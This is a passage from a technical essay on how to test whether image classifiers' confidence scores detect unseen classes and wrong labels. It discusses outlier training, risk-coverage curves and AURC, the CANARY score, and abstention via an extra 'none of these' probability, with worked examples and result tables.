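Confidence on house numbers fell sharply while confidence on known classes barely changed, so the effect can't be equivalent to a change of temperature. The last two rows are less favourable. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, CIFAR-10 is the dataset here most like our forks, because it contains ordinary pictures of animals and vehicles from other classes. Mean confidence on it rose by more than five points.

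Test error rose on all five training sets in Tang and colleagues' comparison, although they say their method does not sacrifice accuracy. The CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy fell by nearly five points to 72%, while its mean confidence on known classes rose to 84%, so its overconfidence grew from about 6 points to about 12. Someone who saw only the house-number histogram would conclude that this network had become much more cautious.

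### Awareness or the training target

Low confidence on outliers can be evidence of awareness even if the network's loss rewarded it during training. A classifier also learns to recognise teapots from a training target, and it gets credit because it recognises teapots that were not in the training set. Outlier training should be judged the same way, by whether the network also gives low confidence on new *kinds* of outlier.

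New images of the same kind used in training are too easy a test. A network trained to give low confidence on noise will also do so on new noise, but after such training, Hein and colleagues' digit classifier still gave letters a mean confidence of 0.75. The blends may have a similar weakness. Autoencoders often produce slightly blurred images, so the classifier could learn to lower its confidence on blurred images, and small pictures of house numbers might have the same effect. A researcher could check this by passing known-class images through the autoencoder without mixing them. If confidence drops sharply on those too, the network has partly learned to detect the autoencoder's output.

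A fuller test would hold out one kind of outlier at a time. Suppose a researcher has noise, textures, animals and household objects, none of them from the known classes:

1. Train one network with no outliers, one with all four kinds, and four more that each leave out one kind.
2. Fit each network's temperature on ID images.
3. Measure confidence on the kind that each network never saw, and on ID images.
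4. Check accuracy and confidence on unusual photographs of known classes.

Suppose mean confidence on household objects is 0.60 without outlier training, 0.50 after training on three other kinds of outlier, and 0.10 after training on all four. Only the first 0.10 of the drop generalised from other kinds of outlier, and the remaining 0.40 required household objects in the training set. The last network could be very useful in a kitchen, but its confidence histogram for household objects would be poor evidence of how it treats outliers it wasn't trained on, such as farm machinery.

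Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that real networks fall in between. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outliers from Tiny-ImageNet. Detection improved on most sets of unseen classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outlier photographs. They also found that a "none of these" class trained on cups worked on bottles but not on hamsters. Together, these results suggest that the benefit depends heavily on how closely the test objects resemble the outliers.

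The fourth step matters because outlier training can make a network too likely to reject images. In the same experiment, accuracy fell on known classes, and by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed. Such a network might report suitably low confidence on an unseen class, such as a fork in a bathtub, but fail on a known one, such as a teapot in the same bathtub. A histogram of its confidence on ObjectNet's unseen classes would make the network look better, but testing it on the known classes would reveal the problem.

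### The wrong question, and a reply

Li and colleagues go much further, arguing from these failures that it is "fundamentally flawed" to detect unfamiliar images with a classifier trained only on known classes, and that a better score or a larger network cannot fix this. In their view, training addresses only label uncertainty (which known class an image belongs to), not OOD uncertainty (whether it belongs to any of them).

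They reject the usual remedies for the same reason. Larger networks learn more features that separate unseen objects from known ones, but slowly. Outlier training prepares the network for the outliers someone chose to include. Modelling the training images does not reliably help either, because the model estimates how common an image is among known images, not among unfamiliar ones. In one comparison, making such a model fit the known images worse steadily improved detection.

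The paper's most surprising argument is that epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the network's parameters, can't be what detects unfamiliar objects. This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate and would vanish with unlimited data, but unfamiliar objects would still exist. The paper illustrates this with a Bayesian last layer, which keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, fitted on fixed features for airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the range narrowed and detection got worse.

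The two questions are different, but their answers can still be correlated, and filtering gives a reason why they often are. The example of a classifier for cars and trucks makes the problem look worse than it is for ImageNet, because separating two classes takes very few features, and a dog may happen to share them. Separating 1,000 classes takes a far richer set of features, so an unseen object is much more likely to lack some of them. Li and colleagues concede a version of this point, saying that extensive pretraining over many classes is useful and generally improves detection.

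Their own oracle partly supports the reply. If a linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples can separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC not far below 0.95, the largest network's features contain most of the information needed. Existing scores, which don't have those examples, still fall well short of this oracle. For large networks, then, missing features are less of a problem than choosing which features to use before seeing any unfamiliar objects. GRAM's results also suggest that a classifier's inner layers respond differently to unfamiliar objects than they do when it makes an ordinary error.

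The argument about unlimited data is weaker when applied to ensembles of whole networks. Unlimited photographs of known classes would not necessarily determine a network's output on forks, so members of an ensemble could still give different outputs for them. In the Bayesian experiment, the features were fixed and only a linear layer could vary, which left much less room for such differences.

The objection is still hard to answer for close lookalikes. If every member of an ensemble relies on the same handle-shaped features, all of them will classify the fork as a spatula, and averaging their confidences will change very little. All 525 classifiers, including the accurate and well-pretrained ones, have the same difficulty with a viceroy butterfly. Even a high overall AUROC does not show that a particular user will not encounter such lookalikes.

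## Testing whether the confidence supports abstention

Low confidence on an image of a fork helps only if someone acts on it. The user, or a program between the classifier and the user, can discard labels whose confidence is below a threshold, so that the fork gets no label instead of "spatula". This is called abstention, and it works when most of the discarded labels are wrong and most of the remaining ones are right. The two histograms show how many known-class and unseen-class images would pass a threshold, but the user needs to know how often the labels that pass are correct.

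### From two histograms to the accuracy of an answer

Let $p$ be the share of incoming images that show unseen classes. Let $f_{\text{ID}}(c)$ be the share of known-class images that receive confidence $c$, and let $f_{\text{OOD}}(c)$ be the share of unseen-class images that receive it. Let $\text{acc}(c)$ be the classifier's accuracy on known-class images with confidence $c$. With binned data, $c$ stands for a bin.

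Out of $N$ images, $N(1-p)f_{\text{ID}}(c)$ show known classes and have confidence $c$, and the classifier labels a share $\text{acc}(c)$ of these correctly. Another $Np\,f_{\text{OOD}}(c)$ show unseen classes at the same confidence, and all their labels are wrong. Dividing the correct labels by all the labels at that confidence gives the accuracy a user would experience:

$$A(c) = \frac{(1-p)\,f_{\text{ID}}(c)\,\text{acc}(c)}{(1-p)\,f_{\text{ID}}(c) + p\,f_{\text{OOD}}(c)}$$

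In the five-bin example, the top bin holds 50% of ID images and 15% of OOD images. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of the ID images in it. If 20% of incoming images show unseen classes, the accuracy in the top bin is

$$A = \frac{0.8 \times 0.50 \times 0.95}{0.8 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.38}{0.43} \approx 0.88$$

Other shares give very different results:

| Share of unseen-class images, $p$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
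|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the top bin | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $(1-p)f_{\text{ID}}(c)$ shows what the histograms contribute:

$$A(c) = \frac{\text{acc}(c)}{1 + \dfrac{p}{1-p}\cdot\dfrac{f_{\text{OOD}}(c)}{f_{\text{ID}}(c)}}$$

Only the ratio of the two heights matters, which is 0.3 in the example. A classifier with 3% of forks and 10% of ID images in its top bin also has a ratio of 0.3, so its confident labels are no more reliable than those of a classifier with 15% of forks there, even though it looks much more cautious.

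Suppose a wrong label is ten times as bad for the user as a missing one. The system should then answer only where accuracy is above 0.9. In the top bin, accuracy is 0.92 at $p = 0.1$, so the system should answer, and 0.88 at $p = 0.2$, so it should abstain. The decision changes at about $p = 0.16$, even though the classifier and its histograms stay the same.

Neither histogram determines $\text{acc}(c)$. Another classifier with the same two histograms might be right on only 70% of the ID images in its top bin, which would reduce 0.88 to 0.65. Measuring $\text{acc}(c)$ requires labelled images of known classes, which should resemble the photographs that users will submit. For odd home photographs, both $f_{\text{ID}}$ and $\text{acc}$ should be measured on ObjectNet's known classes instead of ImageNet.

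The share $p$ depends on where the classifier is used. A test with 50,000 ImageNet images and 32,000 ObjectNet images has $p = 0.39$ only because of the sizes of those collections. Inspecting a random sample of incoming images gives a direct estimate of $p$. A few hundred images are enough for a fair estimate, as in the audit of OOD sets.

We can estimate $p$ from the share of incoming images in the top bin if we assume that the incoming unseen objects get the same confidences as the test objects and that the incoming teapots look like ImageNet's. The top bin should then receive a share $0.50(1-p) + 0.15p$ of all incoming images, so if it receives 43%, $p = 0.2$. But if the incoming teapots are badly lit, the top bin could also receive 43% of the images when there are no unseen objects.

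### Risk and coverage

A threshold accepts every label above it, so the accuracy of a single bin is usually not enough. *Coverage* is the share of all images whose labels the system accepts, and *risk* is the share of accepted labels that are wrong. For $N$ images and a threshold $\tau$,

$$\text{Coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{Risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}$$

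where $c_i$ is the confidence on image $i$, and $e_i$ is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. For an unseen class, $e_i$ is always 1.

To extend the example to all five bins, suppose accuracy on known classes is 0.95, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10 from the highest bin to the lowest. Of 1,000 images, 200 show unseen classes:

| Threshold | Labels accepted | Wrong labels on known classes | Labels on unseen classes | Risk |
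|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 430 | 20 | 30 | 11.6% |
| 0.6 | 620 | 68 | 60 | 20.6% |
| 0.4 | 780 | 128 | 100 | 29.2% |
| 0.2 | 910 | 184 | 150 | 36.7% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 220 | 200 | 42.0% |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Here it is about 0.20, if we treat risk as constant within the top bin. Uninformative confidence would give 0.42, because discarding labels at random leaves the error rate unchanged.

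The best possible AURC is not zero. With overall accuracy $a$, a perfect ordering has no errors until coverage reaches $a$. At any higher coverage $v$, the risk is $1 - a/v$, so the area is

$$\int_a^1 \left(1 - \frac{a}{v}\right)dv = 1 - a + a\ln a$$

With $a = 0.58$, this is about 0.10. Subtracting it from the AURC gives the excess AURC, 0.095 in the example, which measures the ordering and largely removes the effect of accuracy. Excess AURC is useful for comparing confidence scores across networks, while plain AURC is closer to what a user cares about, since a more accurate network makes fewer errors. Both average over thresholds that may never be used. Someone who can tolerate a risk of 12% needs to know only that the system can reach it at 43% coverage.

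### New classes and other errors

The best score for detecting unseen classes may not be the best for detecting wrong labels. The 1,000 images in the example include 580 correct labels, 220 wrong labels on known classes and 200 labels on unseen classes, which are also wrong. A hypothetical score A ranks every known-class image above every unseen-class image but orders the known-class images at random. Score B ranks every correct label above every wrong one but orders the 420 wrong labels at random. For detecting unseen classes, A has an AUROC of 1 and B has 0.86. But if the user accepts the 580 highest-ranked labels, about 160 of them are wrong under A and none under B.

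*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* argues for testing such scores jointly. Researchers on OOD detection, misclassification, abstention and uncertainty estimation often state the same goal of catching a classifier's mistakes, but they use separate tests and seldom compare methods across these fields. OOD detection also requires deciding what counts as an outlier. If a classifier learns to tell apes from bears and then receives a picture of an ape breed missing from its training data, people can disagree about whether the picture is in-distribution, but they can much more easily settle whether the label "ape" is correct.

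Tests that measure only how well confidence detects misclassified images have a different weakness. If a method makes the network less accurate but the additional mistakes are easy to detect, the AUROC for detecting mistakes goes up. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, which trains an extra part of the network to estimate the probability of the correct class, separated right from wrong predictions better than Monte Carlo dropout did. But dropout had improved the network's accuracy. Dropout's AURC, multiplied by 1,000, was 67.0 against ConfidNet's 72.7, so it accepted fewer errors when averaged over thresholds.

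The paper recommends AURC for this reason and uses it to compare methods from all four fields on ordinary test images, distorted images, unfamiliar kinds of known objects, and new classes. No method beat the simple softmax scores across all these image types, although some did better on new classes. These results are for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, again as AURC multiplied by 1,000. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the average of the nearest class, allowing for how much the features normally vary in each direction.

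| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Distorted CIFAR-100 | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of known objects | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny-ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

Values in different rows aren't comparable, because AURC also depends on how many unseen-class images are in each test. Within each row, Mahalanobis distance is better on two of the three new-class sets and worse on everything else. Someone who tested only on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet would choose it and then accept more wrong labels on ordinary images.

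The new-class rows leave out known-class images that the classifier got wrong, because the paper holds that penalising a score for missing those mistakes would distract from new classes. That makes sense when comparing detectors. A test of abstention should include the mistakes, because a deployed system will receive known-class images that it misclassifies, such as teapots, as well as images of new classes, such as forks.

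### CANARY on ObjectNet

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, try to improve on softmax confidence for detecting wrong labels. Confidence compresses all of a network's features into one number. ViT-B/16 has 768 features in its last layer, and around any given image, a small change in 767 of 768 independent directions has no first-order effect on confidence. Their score, CANARY, adds some of the missing information without retraining the network:

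1. Take the last-layer features of the training images that the network labelled correctly. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most, and remove them. The remainder is the residual.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among training images of the *predicted* class.
3. Convert the confidence and the distance to percentiles, $s_m$ and $s_r$, using correctly labelled validation images as the reference. A value near 0 means that the image is unusual for a correct prediction.
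4. Combine them as $S = w\ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$, with the weight $w$ chosen on validation images.

The weight on confidence was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the main networks. With $w = 0.8$, an image with ordinary confidence ($s_m = 0.5$) but a very unusual residual ($s_r = 0.01$) gets the same score as one with both percentiles at 0.23.

Shin and Kim evaluated five networks on 16,825 ObjectNet images that they had not used to develop the score. The next table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong labels:

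| Network | Confidence on ImageNet | Confidence on ObjectNet | CANARY on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.826 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.794 | 0.809 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.802 | 0.820 |

Confidence was a poorer guide to errors on ObjectNet than on ImageNet for every network, so a user can't assume that a risk-coverage curve from ImageNet will hold for unusual photographs. CANARY helped most where confidence had been least informative on ImageNet, but it wasn't always the best score. On Swin-B, a variant of Mahalanobis distance did better, with an excess AURC (multiplied by 1,000; lower is better) of 101 against CANARY's 113. On ResNet-50, CANARY did better, with 118 against 134.

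CANARY's main advantage is that it rarely does worse than confidence alone. Measured by excess AURC, it matched or improved on confidence in 382 of 385 other combinations of network and shifted images. By contrast, a nearest-neighbour method designed for OOD detection had an AUROC of only 0.35 on ObjectNet with ResNet-50, so it tended to give wrong labels better scores than right ones.

The ObjectNet set almost certainly contains only known classes, so its results should not be taken as evidence about unfamiliar objects. Shin and Kim do not list the classes, but they describe ObjectNet as a covariate shift, and their measure requires some images that the network labels correctly, which is impossible for an unseen class such as forks. The set's size is also consistent with known classes. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) counts 18,574 images in the 113 classes shared with ImageNet, so Shin and Kim's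 16,825 could be a slightly stricter selection of these. The 200 unseen classes have nearly twice as many images.

The study therefore measures how well confidence and CANARY catch mistakes on things like overturned teapots, but it gives no direct evidence about novelty. CANARY might detect many forks, because a fork's residual could be far from those of the spatulas in the training set. But Shin and Kim acknowledge that it misses errors where the image is typical of the wrong class, and a fork with its tines hidden might be such a case. A researcher could test this by adding ObjectNet's unseen classes, counting every label the classifier gives them as wrong, and comparing the risk-coverage curves at several values of $p$.

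### Abstention with its own probability

Everything so far treats abstention as a yes-or-no decision made after classification. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) instead gives abstention a probability alongside the $K$ classes, as the "none of these" output does. Unlike most ways of training such an output, this method needs no images of unseen classes.

They compare it with a common rule that uses a separate score $u(x)$, which should be high for images unlike the training data. The rule abstains whenever $u(x)$ exceeds a fixed threshold, however strongly the classifier favours one class. A slight increase in $u(x)$ can therefore change the probability of "none of these" from 0 to 1. Their alternative works as follows:

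1. Fit a temperature $T$ on ID validation images.
2. Compute $u(x)$ for the same images, and relabel the 5% with the highest values as class $K+1$, "none of these".
3. Fit a nonlinear function $\tau$ that converts $u(x)$ into an extra logit, by minimising the usual classification loss on the relabelled images.
4. For a new image, apply the softmax to all $K+1$ logits:

$$p_{K+1} = \frac{e^{\tau(u(x))}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j/T} + e^{\tau(u(x))}}$$

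For a two-class network with scaled logits of 2 and 0, an extra logit of 1 gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.09 for the classes and 0.24 for "none of these". Raising the extra logit to 3 changes these to 0.26, 0.04 and 0.71. The system abstains when the extra logit is the largest, so it abstains only in the second case. An unusual teapot with a very high teapot logit can therefore keep its correct label, but an unusual fork with a very high spatula logit can also be labelled a spatula.

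Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz fitted the method on half of ImageNet's validation set and tested it on the other half and on several other sets. For unseen classes, the error rate is the share of images on which the system failed to abstain. Each entry shows the result with the fixed threshold, then with the unified method, in per cent:

| Test images | Score $u(x)$ | Error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, known classes | Largest logit, with sign reversed | 25.2 → 25.4 | 6.2 → 5.6 |
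| NINCO, unseen classes | Largest logit, with sign reversed | 77.2 → 75.0 | 40.3 → 37.0 |
| iNaturalist, unseen classes | Largest logit, with sign reversed | 51.8 → 48.3 | 22.6 → 17.3 |
| ImageNet, known classes | Mahalanobis distance | 34.1 → 33.6 | 21.4 → 19.8 |
| NINCO, unseen classes | Mahalanobis distance | 30.8 → 30.4 | 18.6 → 17.1 |

The improvements are fairly consistent but small, and the choice of $u(x)$ matters much more. With the largest logit, the system still labels three-quarters of NINCO's images. Mahalanobis distance reduces this to 30% but raises the error rate on known classes by about eight percentage points, counting abstentions there as errors. If we weight the error rates on known classes and NINCO by $1-p$ and $p$, the largest logit gives the lower overall error when fewer than about 16% of images resemble NINCO's, and Mahalanobis distance does above that share. Choosing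 the better system therefore again requires some idea of $p$.

I would be cautious about calling the abstention probability calibrated. If it were, 70% of the images with $p_{K+1} = 0.7$ would show unseen classes. But the share of unseen classes among such images rises with $p$, just as accuracy in the top bin falls with it. The method has no examples of unseen classes to learn from, so it learns to recognise the most unusual 5% of *known-class* images. With the largest logit, the ECE is 5.6% on ImageNet and 37.0% on NINCO, so this learning carries over only partly to unseen classes. Testing the abstention probability properly would require a mixture of known and unseen classes in realistic proportions.

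### Two estimates that measure nearly the same thing

The extra logit helps most if $u(x)$ contains information that the other logits lack. Researchers often try to provide this by splitting uncertainty into its aleatoric part (ambiguity) and its epistemic part (unfamiliarity). For $M$ networks with class probabilities $p^{(m)}$ and average $\bar{p}$, the usual formula is

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr) + I$$

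where $H$ is entropy. The average entropy of the individual networks is the aleatoric part, and $I$, which measures their disagreement, is the epistemic part. If two networks both output [0.5, 0.5], the total entropy is 0.69 and all of it is aleatoric. If one outputs [1, 0] and the other [0, 1], the total is the same but all of it is epistemic.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested how well the split works on real images in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). They applied it to twelve methods on ImageNet, including ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and measured how similarly the two parts ranked the images. The rank correlations were between 0.78 and 0.99, so an image with a high value for one part nearly always had a high value for the other. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data, but the researchers estimated that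 this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

The earlier comparison in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* supports the same conclusion. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, disagreement between Monte Carlo dropout passes had an AURC of 453 on house numbers, slightly worse than the 429 for average entropy, even though disagreement should have been especially good at detecting new classes.

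Using two unrelated scores seems to work better than splitting one. Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax network. Mahalanobis distance also detected distorted ImageNet pictures best, but it had been fitted to distortions of exactly that strength, and its lead disappeared on stronger ones. Those pictures all show known classes, so this part of the benchmark doesn't test whether any of the scores would detect an unfamiliar object such as a fork.

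Most methods performed almost equally well at abstention on ordinary ImageNet images. Two of them had been the best at separating right from wrong labels, but they lost that advantage once the measure included their lower accuracy.

### Matching claims to tests

| Claim about a classifier | Test that would support it |
|---|---|
| Its confidence on unseen classes is low | Histogram of those images after recalibration on ID images, compared with a limit set in advance |
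| Its confidence is lower on unseen classes than on known ones | Both histograms and the AUROC, with similar photographs in both sets |
| It distinguishes new classes from its ordinary mistakes | AUROC between *misclassified* known-class images and unseen-class images |
| Its confidence shows which labels are likely to be wrong | Risk-coverage curve on labelled images like those it will receive |
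| Users can rely on its labels above a threshold | Risk at that threshold on a mixture with a realistic share of unseen classes |
| Its probability of "none of these" is accurate | Calibration over all $K+1$ outcomes on the same kind of mixture |
| It separates unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones | Two weakly correlated scores, one that detects unseen classes and one that tracks human disagreement about labels |
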